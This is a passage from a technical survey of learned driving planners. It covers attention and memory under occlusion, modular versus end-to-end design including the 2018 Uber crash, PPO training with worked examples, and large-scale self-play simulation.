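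where *d* is the length of the query and the keys. Another car adds one more term to the sum, and reordering the cars leaves the sum unchanged.

Three DQN networks of about equal size were each trained 120 times at a simulated four-way junction with up to 15 vehicles. The car could speed up, slow down or do neither, and it received a reward of 1 for driving at top speed and −5 for a collision. The network that received a plain list of vehicles drove fast and crashed often. The network that received a grid of two-metre squares learned to brake, but waited until the junction was completely clear. The attention network slowed down for approaching traffic, used the gaps, and earned the most reward. All three received the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the gain did not come from handling hidden traffic better.

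*DriveZero* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's driving team, describes the same idea on a larger scale. Its planner, DriveRL, receives up to 96 road users and 256 map elements, with the state of each traffic light attached to the elements it governs. The car's own state is the only query, and it attends to the road users in two layers and to the map in a third. Sisask and colleagues let every element attend to every other, so their network can relate two other cars to each other. With 63 objects and 200 road elements, that takes about 69,000 comparisons per layer. DriveRL's single query needs at most 352 comparisons to cover its whole input once.

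### Experiments with hidden objects

Sometimes a car can find out what is hidden by moving. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained DQN policies in a traffic simulator to turn left across two lanes while objects blocked the view. The networks had no recurrent memory, but their input was a grid of the road that marked which squares were out of sight, so they could distinguish an empty square from an unknown one.

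With a 90-metre obstruction, a policy that could only wait or go completed the turn in 26.3% of trials and collided in 27.9%. A policy that could also creep forward completed 96.3% and collided in 3.7%. With a 30-metre obstruction, creeping cut the collision rate from 29.2% to 7.1%. A hand-written rule that crept forward and crossed only when there was plenty of time never collided, but it ran out of time in 12% to 17% of trials and took about twice as long. The other cars in these trials never braked for the turning car, so the collision rates are probably higher than they would be with drivers who react. In POMDP terms, creeping changes which observations the sensors can return. Memory can't replace it, because memory holds no information about a car that has never come into view.

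Memory matters when something was visible and then disappears, as in the van example. The closest test used a walking robot. In *Deep Visual Navigation under Partial Observability*, Ai, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a Spot robot by imitation on 7.6 hours of recordings and had it walk down a corridor past five baskets. Its camera lost sight of a basket at less than 60 centimetres, so the robot had to remember where the basket was. A network with LSTM-style memory at three depths of its convolutional layers passed all five baskets in 90% of runs, the same rate as a person steering the robot through its camera. The rate was 30% for a network that used only the current frame and 20% for one that used five stacked frames.

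An LSTM attached only to the final, compressed image features also reached only 20%. Ai and colleagues argue that this is because compression discards the fine spatial detail the robot needs to get round an object. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs each, so the difference between 20% and 30% means little, but 90% is well above both.

Effects have been smaller in tests on recorded driving. The forecasting model in *MemAnchorWorld* (2026) predicts which space around the car other objects will occupy over the next three seconds. Retrieving stored features from earlier frames raised the overlap between predicted and actual occupied space from 22.03% to 22.25%. An average over whole scenes gives little weight to the few hidden objects, so it may understate how much memory helps with them.

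Some driving agents built on language models have a different kind of memory, which stores lessons from earlier drives. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) reports a test on 40 situations, reconstructed from real traffic, in which another car cut in. The agent without this memory avoided a collision in 87.5% of them, and the agents with it in 77.5% to 82.5%. The differences were not statistically significant, and the agent without memory did so well that there was little room for improvement.

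### Why strong planners get by with little memory

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in their simulator, Gigaflow. According to Sisask and colleagues, the policy has no recurrent stage, and it still scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks. DriveRL receives the current frame and the four before it, spanning 0.8 seconds at five frames a second. It outscored a replay of the recorded human driving on nuPlan.

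Sisask and colleagues trained one policy with an LSTM and another that applied attention to the current state alone. In replayed real scenarios, the LSTM policy collided in 4.32% of cases and the attention policy in 2.20%, even though the LSTM policy had trained on eleven times as much driving. The networks also differ in how they combine objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. But the lack of memory can't have been a severe handicap, even though the simulator hid some things, such as each car's tyre grip, that a policy could infer only from how the car had responded. The attention policy most likely managed without memory because the simulator gave it exact positions and speeds, so a single frame already contained most of what an LSTM would have to work out from several.

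None of this shows that a real car can manage without memory. If the woman is behind the van for two seconds, DriveRL's 0.8 seconds of history will no longer include her, unless another part of the system keeps her on the list. A simulator with exact positions can keep her there. In a real car, the recognition or prediction software has to track her, so that software holds the memory instead. Sisask and colleagues, who want to drive on real streets in Tartu, write that their policies will need training with occlusions and detection errors. *Pictura* (2026) describes a simulator that partly meets this need. Each car in self-play receives an image rendered from its own position, in which a van hides whatever is behind it.

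### How history can mislead a policy

Memory carries a risk for policies that learn by imitation, because a network that sees past frames can learn to repeat the driver's last action. It doesn't need that action as an input, since it can infer it from how the scene moved between two frames. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. If a driver changes the steering or pedals in one frame out of 50, a network that repeats the last action matches the recording 98% of the time. It fails in the other 2%, when the driver reacted to something, such as the woman stepping out.

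An open-loop test hides this fault because the history in a recording is always the human's. One frame after the human brakes, a network that repeats the last action brakes too. In closed loop the history comes from the policy's own driving. A car that has stopped at a red light has a history of standing still, so it may stay stopped after the light turns green. RL is less exposed to this problem because the reward depends on the outcome, and a car that never moves gets no reward for progress.

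Ai and colleagues took two such precautions with their robot. They randomly dropped parts of the memory during training so that the network would not rely on the similarity between successive frames. They also rebalanced the recordings, because a network trained on the raw data might learn only to go forward.

Experiments on robot arms show that memory can help or hurt. In *RecallFlow* (2026), policies without memory never beat chance on tasks that required remembering an earlier scene. A policy with a long history succeeded at least 99% of the time when it had one item to remember. On a task with several items, it succeeded 70.7% of the time, but only 15.0% with a fourth container to track. On separate tasks where the current view was enough, the same policy did worse with the long history than with none.

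A planner's earlier plans can also make its new ones worse. Some end-to-end systems feed the previous plan into the current one so that the car doesn't keep switching between plans. In *Not All History Helps*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on recorded drives and varied how many earlier plans it received, spaced half a second apart. The share of planned paths that overlapped another road user was 0.66% with one earlier plan, 0.83% with two and 0.87% with four. They argue that old plans contain assumptions, such as that the car will keep cruising, that become wrong when it has to brake.

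Ordinary attention can't reject every old plan, because its weights always add up to 1. It can only shift weight from one old plan to another. Liu and colleagues added a gate that can reduce the influence of the past as a whole. In open-loop tests on drives with braking, stopping and restarting, the gate alone cut the average collision rate from 3.08% to about 1.96%. *MomADv2* (2026) describes a stricter rule that uses an earlier planning state only if it matches the current command (left, straight or right) and follows on without a break in time.

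### Whether attention weights explain a decision

Attention weights are easy to display, but they may not be the reasons for a decision. Leurent and Mercat drew lines from the car to the vehicles around it, with thicker lines for larger weights. The network had two sets of weights, one mainly on traffic from the left and the other on traffic from the front and right. In one scene, the car waited at the junction while an approaching vehicle had a large attention weight. When that vehicle began to turn off, its attention weight dropped and the car pulled out.

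This is what one would expect if the weight drove the decision, but the vehicle's change of heading could also have separately caused the drop in weight and the decision to go. A weight is only one factor in what a vehicle contributes. A vehicle with a large weight but a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, and later layers can cancel out what it does add.

A sensible-looking attention map doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Breakout, the attention of Sorokin and colleagues' soft-attention agent visibly followed the ball, and El Sallab and colleagues cited this when they proposed attention for driving. But the agent scored 11 on that game, against 241 for the plain DQN.

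A more direct test is to change the input and check whether the decision changes. Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines at junctions from their policy in 63 scenarios, and its yielding changed in only one, so the policy was barely using the lines, however much attention it gave them. The same test would work in the van example, by removing the van from the input and checking whether the car still slows down.

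## Should the three tasks be kept apart or trained as one?

A planner like DriveRL can work with less than a second of history only if the software that supplies its input keeps track of people it can't currently see, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The information one stage passes to the next therefore limits how well the car can drive. Some systems pass a few numbers per object, while others pass everything a network has learned about the scene. Their developers disagree about which is safer.

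### From object lists to shared features

The planner gets the least information when it is a separate program that receives a list of objects from the recognition software. Each entry might hold ten numbers for the object's type, position, size, heading and speed. If a pedestrian is looking at her phone, the planner can't take that into account unless an engineer has added a field for it. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) described this arrangement, with a standalone model for each task, as the usual one in industry. Another arrangement shares the early layers of one network among the tasks and gives each task its own output branch, or head. This saves computation, but the heads don't receive each other's results, and training for one task can worsen performance on another.

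Early end-to-end networks turned camera images directly into driving commands. According to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), concerns about safety and interpretability then led researchers to designs that keep some of the modules. The best known is UniAD, built by Hu and colleagues. It first combines the images from several cameras into a grid of learned features, laid out as if seen from above. A tracking module keeps a vector for each road user, and a mapping module keeps one for each lane, divider and crossing. A vector of 256 numbers, for example, can hold about 25 times as much as the ten-number list entry, and training determines what goes into it. One module then forecasts where each road user will go, and another forecasts which squares of the road will be occupied. The planner combines the car's own vector with the feature grid and outputs a path.

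Each UniAD module still has its own training labels and a readable output, but training on the planning error adjusts all the modules. The planner can also recover from some upstream mistakes because it has direct access to the feature grid. Hu and colleagues found a case in which the tracker missed objects but the planned path was still reasonable.

A vision-language-action model is a network trained on images and text, then trained further to output driving actions. It has no list of road users. NVIDIA's model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then outputs a path of 64 points, ten per second. A decoder expresses the path as accelerations and curvatures that a real car can follow. The explanation is the only readable step between the images and the path, and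 the path doesn't have to agree with it. Further training with RL raised NVIDIA's measure of that agreement by 37%, so the two had not always matched before.

Waymo's system passes both learned vectors and readable objects from recognition to prediction and planning. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a model with two parts that process the sensor readings. A fast part fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects along with learned vectors. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, draws the map and generates the car's path.

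During training, error signals flow through the whole Waymo model, as in an end-to-end system. But the model also produces a compact layer of objects, their attributes and road elements. Waymo uses this layer to check paths while the car is driving, to build simulations and to score driving for RL. The car runs a smaller model that Waymo trains to imitate the large one.

### What the intermediate tasks add

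To measure the value of the intermediate tasks, Hu and colleagues removed them from UniAD and retrained it. They tested on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that overlap another road user.

| Tasks trained besides planning | Average distance from the human's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasts | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
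| The same plus occupancy forecasts | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All of them, as separate heads | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The full system's collision rate was 44% lower than the plain network's. Extra labels alone don't explain this, because the version with separate heads had labels for the same tasks and did worst. The difference is that UniAD's planner could use the other modules' results.

Most of the improvement came with the occupancy forecast. Part of it probably comes from Hu and colleagues' hand-coded step, which shifts the finished path away from squares that the forecast marks as occupied. In a separate test, this step cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the path slightly further from the human's. So some of the benefit probably came from a readable forecast that ordinary code could use.

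All these numbers come from open-loop tests, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out, and distance from the recorded path is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) also questions nuScenes as a test, because the car's own speed and recent motion may be enough to do well on it.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports later closed-loop tests of UniAD, in which the original model had a driving score of 45.12. A new way of learning speed lowered the score to 40.50, but combining it with a new planning head raised the score to 59.44. The paper's explanation is that UniAD's planner compresses the whole scene into a single vector, whereas the new head has a separate vector for each criterion, such as safety or progress. If that is right, information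 can be lost inside an end-to-end network too.

It is also unclear which intermediate tasks a planner needs. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites earlier experiments with PARA-Drive, in which planning depended much more on some of the earlier modules than on others. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) introduced a network that drops UniAD's chain of modules and its hand-made 3D labels. Its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, against 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. This is again an open-loop result, and the two networks differ in many ways, but it shows that a network can reach a low collision rate without UniAD's modules.

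### The sample-complexity argument

The best-known theoretical case for separating the tasks comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), two researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They asked in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* how many examples it takes to establish that a system almost never fails.

Suppose the permitted failure rate is ε, and engineers only want to distinguish a system that meets it from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails on average once in every 1/(2ε) examples, which is once in 500 million for ε = 10⁻⁹. With far fewer examples than that, both systems will probably show no failures, and the engineers can't tell them apart. Training a system to meet that rate may take far more examples.

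Now suppose the system has a module for avoiding other vehicles, and let *g* be the event that it fails. For this to happen, a vehicle must be in a dangerous position (*z*₂) and the detector must miss it (*z*₁):

$$\Pr[g]=\Pr[z_2]\,\Pr[z_1\mid z_2]$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a dangerous vehicle than any other. They argue that dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easier to detect, and that rare types of vehicle are more often off to the side. If they are right, the probability of failure is at most the probability that a vehicle is dangerous multiplied by the probability that the detector misses a vehicle, and engineers can estimate both from ordinary traffic.

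Adding independent detectors multiplies in more small numbers. The argument allows some dependence through a factor *c*, which limits how much more likely one event becomes when the others have happened. If *g* requires *T* events together,

$$\Pr[g]\le c^{T}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr[z_t]$$

With three events of probability 10⁻⁶ each and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The events are common enough to test. If an event with probability *p* never occurs in *m* random examples, then with confidence 1 − δ,

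$$p\le\frac{4\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The bound covers all three events at once if δ is replaced by δ/3. For 99% confidence it is then 4 ln(300)/*m*, or about 22.8/*m*, so 23 million examples without a miss are enough to show that each probability is below 10⁻⁶. Testing the whole system directly to the same standard would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ examples.

The result depends heavily on *c*. An overturned lorry could confuse the camera, radar and lidar detectors all at once. Suppose the radar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses, and the lidar misses half of those that both miss. The chance that all three fail is then 5 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 40 billion times the bound. The 23 million examples can't confirm that *c* is small. To show that the radar misses only about one in a million of the vehicles the camera misses, the engineers would need roughly a million camera misses, which would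 take about 10¹² examples at one miss per million. This is still far fewer than 5 × 10¹⁷, but it is over 40,000 times the 23 million that the argument seems to require.

The multiplication also works only for parts that back each other up. Recognition, prediction and planning form a chain, in which one failure can be enough to cause a crash. If each failed once in a million cases, the chain could fail three times in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own bound for a whole system is the sum of its modules' failure probabilities, plus the chance that the system fails although every module works. They take that chance to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. So the argument supports redundant sensors more strongly than it supports dividing driving into three tasks.

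Work on models that reason in steps gives some support to both sides. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to the length of the chain if the data show only the final answer, but doesn't grow with length if they show every step. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the final answer takes no examples to learn, while the steps can take arbitrarily many. That resembles El Sallab and colleagues' objection that a sub-task can be harder than driving. These theorems concern models that apply one function repeatedly, so they extend to driving only by analogy.

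### Inspecting and testing each part

The practical case for separation is simpler, because engineers can trace faults and test each part alone. If the car fails to slow for the van, an engineer can check whether the woman was on the list. If she was, the fault lies in prediction or planning, and the engineer can test the planner on thousands of invented lists. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, adds that separate teams can develop the parts independently. Mobileye has since argued against a single end-to-end network on similar grounds, listing transparency, controllability and performance as requirements for a driving system.

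Joint training makes a model harder to diagnose, even when it still produces readable intermediate outputs. Guan and colleagues note that engineers may struggle to find out why a unified model failed, or which component to credit when it does well. UniAD's planner can ignore errors in the object list and still drive well, so it could also drive badly by ignoring a correct list.

### What a boundary can lose

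Engineers have to decide in advance what each module will output. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) illustrates the problem with a ball on the road. On a residential street, a child may follow it, so the car should brake. On a motorway, sharp braking may be more dangerous than hitting the ball. The planner can apply these rules only if engineers included "ball" among the object types that the recognition module outputs.

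Separately trained parts may also be optimized for the wrong goal, which was one reason El Sallab and colleagues preferred a single network. A detector that finds more parked cars but misses more moving ones nearby can score higher and make the car drive worse.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how a boundary can discard information the system already has. On the evening of 18 March, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software was doing as the car approached at about 45 mph (20 metres a second):

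| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
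| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough. But whenever the recognition software changed her classification, the prediction software stopped using her earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software treated her as stationary. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software built up a short history, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It never predicted that she would keep walking across. With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer past her on the right, the direction she was walking in.

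The system could increase its braking at 5 m/s³, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². At those limits the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop. It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could have let it stop in time. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop. The software was designed to wait another second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

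The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone distracted her, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture. The software wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so keeping the pedestrian's history might not have been enough without a correct label. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

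Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because the company changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history helped on its own.

Both sides can cite this crash. A hand-designed interface discarded the information the planner needed most, which is an argument for joint training. But the NTSB could trace the failure to a particular rule because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment, and Uber could fix that rule without merging the modules into one network.

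### The dispute between Waymo and its rivals

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo argued for a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. It described the industry's early collections of specialised models as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. It also rejected the opposite approach, a network that goes straight from pixels to steering commands, because engineers can't easily understand its decisions. Waymo therefore adds a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path.

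Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said more bluntly in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that, at the company's scale, a purely end-to-end system can't "meet our safety bar". Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing end-to-end driving, and noted that the standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start. Waymo also had a commercial reason for its December 2025 post. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that the company wanted to explain how its technology differs from its competitors'.

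Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued for end-to-end training in a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He conceded that modular systems may be easier to build and debug at first, but argued that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that it is easier to learn them from data. He also argued that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined, and that in an end-to-end system the training signal can flow through all three. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that the post followed his talk at a computer vision conference.

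Wayve, a British company, made a similar case earlier. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on work at Wayve, criticizes modular systems for relying on hand-written planning rules, which assume that engineers can list every driving situation in advance. It describes how Wayve first used deep RL to teach a car to follow quiet country lanes, and a year later drove in complex city traffic with a policy trained by imitation.

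These arguments combine two separate questions. The first is whether to write the planner by hand or train it. Wayve's objection to rules and Elluswamy's point about human values both concern this question, but a modular system can have a trained planner too, as DriveRL shows. The second is whether to train all the stages together, and only the argument about interfaces applies to it. Waymo agrees with its rivals on most of this, since it trains its planner from data and passes learned vectors and error signals through the whole model. They still disagree about whether a system also needs a readable layer and an independent check that uses it.

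The companies' systems make the division between them even less clear. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes networks that label pixels, detect objects and estimate depth, but doesn't say how much the planner relies on them. NVIDIA's model outputs a path and a written explanation, unlike the pixels-to-steering system that Waymo criticises. *Alpamayo-R1* credits end-to-end training with removing hand-built interfaces, but describes current end-to-end systems as fragile in rare, dangerous situations and proposes written reasoning as part of the remedy.

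### How few comparisons there are

None of these companies has supported its position with a published test in which only the design differs. Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end driving, but its posts include no results from the attempt. Its crash record reflects its sensors, maps and choice of cities as well as its software design. NVIDIA reports that, in closed-loop simulation, its model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that outputs only a path. Both versions are end-to-end, so the comparison measures the value of written reasoning, not of separate modules.

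Academic comparisons are also scarce, and Kapse calls the lack of direct ones a research gap. He proposes a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing a design, and its recommendations fully or partly matched seven of ten systems that engineers had built. That measures agreement with past choices, which may have been wrong. The closest to a controlled test is still UniAD's ablation, which varied the tasks within one network but did not test it in closed-loop driving. Toromanoff and colleagues did test in closed loop, and their gain from segmentation labels is consistent with UniAD's result.

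## How does a planner learn in simulation and then drive from cameras?

Toromanoff and colleagues trained their vision layers before using RL because one reward per step is too weak a signal to train a whole vision network. Larger systems face the same problem and need more computation, because a planner can need billions of practice steps to learn driving by trial and error, and each step takes longer if it involves processing camera images. Some groups therefore train a planner on exact object lists and connect it to cameras afterwards. Others start with a camera-based model that already drives passably and use RL only to improve it. The systems in this section all use the same RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), at some stage.

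### How PPO changes a policy

PPO has an actor and a critic, like DDPG, but doesn't keep a long memory of past experience. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes one round as running the current policy and recording what happens, estimating how good each action was, then repeatedly adjusting both networks on that batch. The next round collects new driving data.

The actor outputs a probability for each action. Suppose that as the car approaches the van, these are 0.8 for keeping speed and 0.2 for slowing. The critic estimates *V*(*s*), the total reward the car can expect from its current state. After each step, the error in that estimate is

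$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had estimated. But a crash often results from something the car did several steps earlier. PPO therefore credits each action with the errors of later steps too, at a weight that shrinks with every step. The sum is the action's advantage:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

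DriveRL uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so the weight on later errors falls by about 6% per step. Suppose the critic's estimate for the approach to the van is 2.0. The car keeps its speed for two steps and collects a reward of 0.1 each time. After the second step the woman walks out, and the critic's estimate for the new state is −6. On the third step the car hits her, the reward is −10 and the episode ends. The three errors are 0.08, −7.84 and −4.0. The first error alone makes the first decision to keep speed look slightly good, but the decision's advantage, which includes the later errors, is 0.08 − 0.94 × 7.84 − 0.88 × 4.0, or about −10.8.

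The update then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Let ρ be the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability. Simply maximising ρ*A* would push the probability of keeping speed towards zero because of one crash. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes such updates as excessively large and limits them with a clipped objective:

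$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

With ε = 0.2, lowering the probability of keeping speed from 0.8 to 0.64 raises this term from −10.8 to −8.7. Lowering it further doesn't raise the term any more, so the next reduction has to wait for a new batch of driving. The minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If updates for other situations raised it to 1.0, ρ would be 1.25. The unclipped term, −13.5, would be lower than the clipped one, −13.0, so training would still push the probability back down. The clip removes the incentive for large changes, but they can still happen because all situations share the same network weights.

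Researchers now run this cycle at large scale, as in DriveRL. According to *DriveZero*, each round collects 110 steps from each of 196,608 simulated worlds, or about 22 million steps, and goes through them four times. The 2,400 rounds produce roughly 52 billion steps, or about 330 years of driving at five steps a second. Training took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors (GPUs).

### What a step costs

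Each simulation step takes little compute when the policy receives a list of objects. Gigaflow uses a small network of six million parameters, and its simulator only has to move boxes around a map. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated and trained on 4.4 billion steps an hour on one machine with eight GPUs, and the full run of a trillion steps took less than ten days. They estimated the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, so the full 1.6 billion kilometres would cost less than $8,000.

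Images take far more computation, because the simulator has to draw them and a large vision network has to process each one. Shi and colleagues collected 100 million steps in CARLA in about six days, or roughly 190 a second, using 40 GPUs. At that rate a trillion steps would take about 160 years. Each copy of CARLA needs around 6 GB of GPU memory, and the copies often crashed. The group ended up running 64 copies on 32 older GPUs and the driving model on eight newer ones.

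Part of this computing time is spent running CARLA, and a simpler simulator can remove it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws road users as plain boxes, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It produces images about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM's realistic renderer. With a full-sized driving model, however, most of the time goes into running and training the model, which faster drawing doesn't speed up.

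### Self-play without human data

Simulation steps that take little compute are useful only if the simulated traffic is worth practising in. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and drivers that follow hand-written rules react in a few fixed ways. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, so the traffic becomes more skilful as training goes on.

Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, uses no recordings of human driving. It randomly stretches, skews and mirrors its eight maps, which have 136 kilometres of road in total. It places up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination. One network controls every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

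The reward combines reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane, with penalties for running red lights and for harsh acceleration. The weights on these terms vary between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Because each copy of the planner receives only its own weights, it has to learn to drive among others without being told their styles.

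Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon predicts its outcome well. The advantages at those steps are then close to zero, so PPO learns almost nothing from them. The group discarded up to 80% of the steps, those with advantages closest to zero, to concentrate training on actions that turned out clearly better or worse than the critic had estimated.

Some skills appeared only after very long training. In one test, a blockage forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only the cars already on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them did. The cars needed a trillion steps to learn to handle a junction where three streams of traffic merge without traffic lights.

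Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on scenes that Waymo recorded. It beat the best specialised system in each. On nuPlan's main set of scenarios with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a hand-designed planner.

The planner collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The group attributed nine of these collisions to faulty data, such as another road user appearing inside the car's own outline, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other drivers running red lights. In Waymax, the planner collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the group judged that it could have avoided five of these collisions. The group was classifying its own system's failures, although it also published videos of every infraction.

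In the best-known result, the policy drives for an average of 17.5 years, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents. The group measured this in Gigaflow itself, after reducing the random disturbances and setting every road user to prioritise safety. For comparison, they give one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for US drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. But human drivers share the road with drunk and distracted people, while the policy shared it with cautious copies of itself. The result shows that these copies can drive together for a very long time without a crash, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash in real traffic. Sisask and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Gigaflow in Tartu also scored lower, for reasons explained in the next section.

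### Conventions that people don't share

Copies of a planner that practise only with each other can settle on habits that nobody else follows. When two cars meet beside the parked van, where there is room for only one, they avoid a collision if the faster car always goes first or if the slower one always does. Self-play rewards either rule as long as every copy follows it. A human driver coming the other way may follow a different rule, so both cars may go at once.

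Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call these "alien driving conventions". They consider careful reward design and random variation in the simulator, the usual remedies, to be brittle and laborious. Gigaflow relies on both, though its policy scored better on a test of human-like driving than several models that learned from recordings.

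Their own remedy is to add a little human driving data to training. The policy still learns by self-play with a simple reward for reaching its destination safely, but a second term in the training objective keeps it close to recorded human behaviour. They needed 30 minutes of recordings, about 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods, and trained the policy in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. It coordinated well with recorded human drivers that it had not trained on. However, recorded drivers don't react to the policy, so this test can't show how people would respond to it.

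Simulated drivers trained only to copy people often collide when many of them share a scene, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) noted in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. The approach developed in response to this problem, using self-play to reduce collisions and human data to keep the driving human-like.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, replaced the recordings with a model of human driving. They first trained a large reference model, π_ref, to predict what human drivers do next. During self-play, each action then earns an extra reward for being something a person might do:

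$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

An action with probability 0.3 under the reference model adds −1.2α, and one with probability 0.001 adds −6.9α. A second term in the objective penalises the policy when its action probabilities differ from the reference model's. Unlike a recording, the reference model can score actions in situations that no human driver got into, such as a near miss between two copies of the policy.

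On a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with real traffic, plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACeR closed a little over half of the gap between self-play and the best imitation model, and its policy ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models. The reference model also let Chang and colleagues drop the reward for reaching a destination, which had encouraged earlier self-play agents to rush. They designed SPACeR to supply realistic traffic for testing other planners. The scores measure how closely its driving resembles human driving and don't show how well it would drive a passenger.

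### A teacher with exact inputs and a student with cameras

All these policies need a list of exact positions, which a real car doesn't have. Xiaomi's driving team dealt with this by training a planner, DriveRL, separately from a vision network and then joining the two into a camera-based system, DriveZero.

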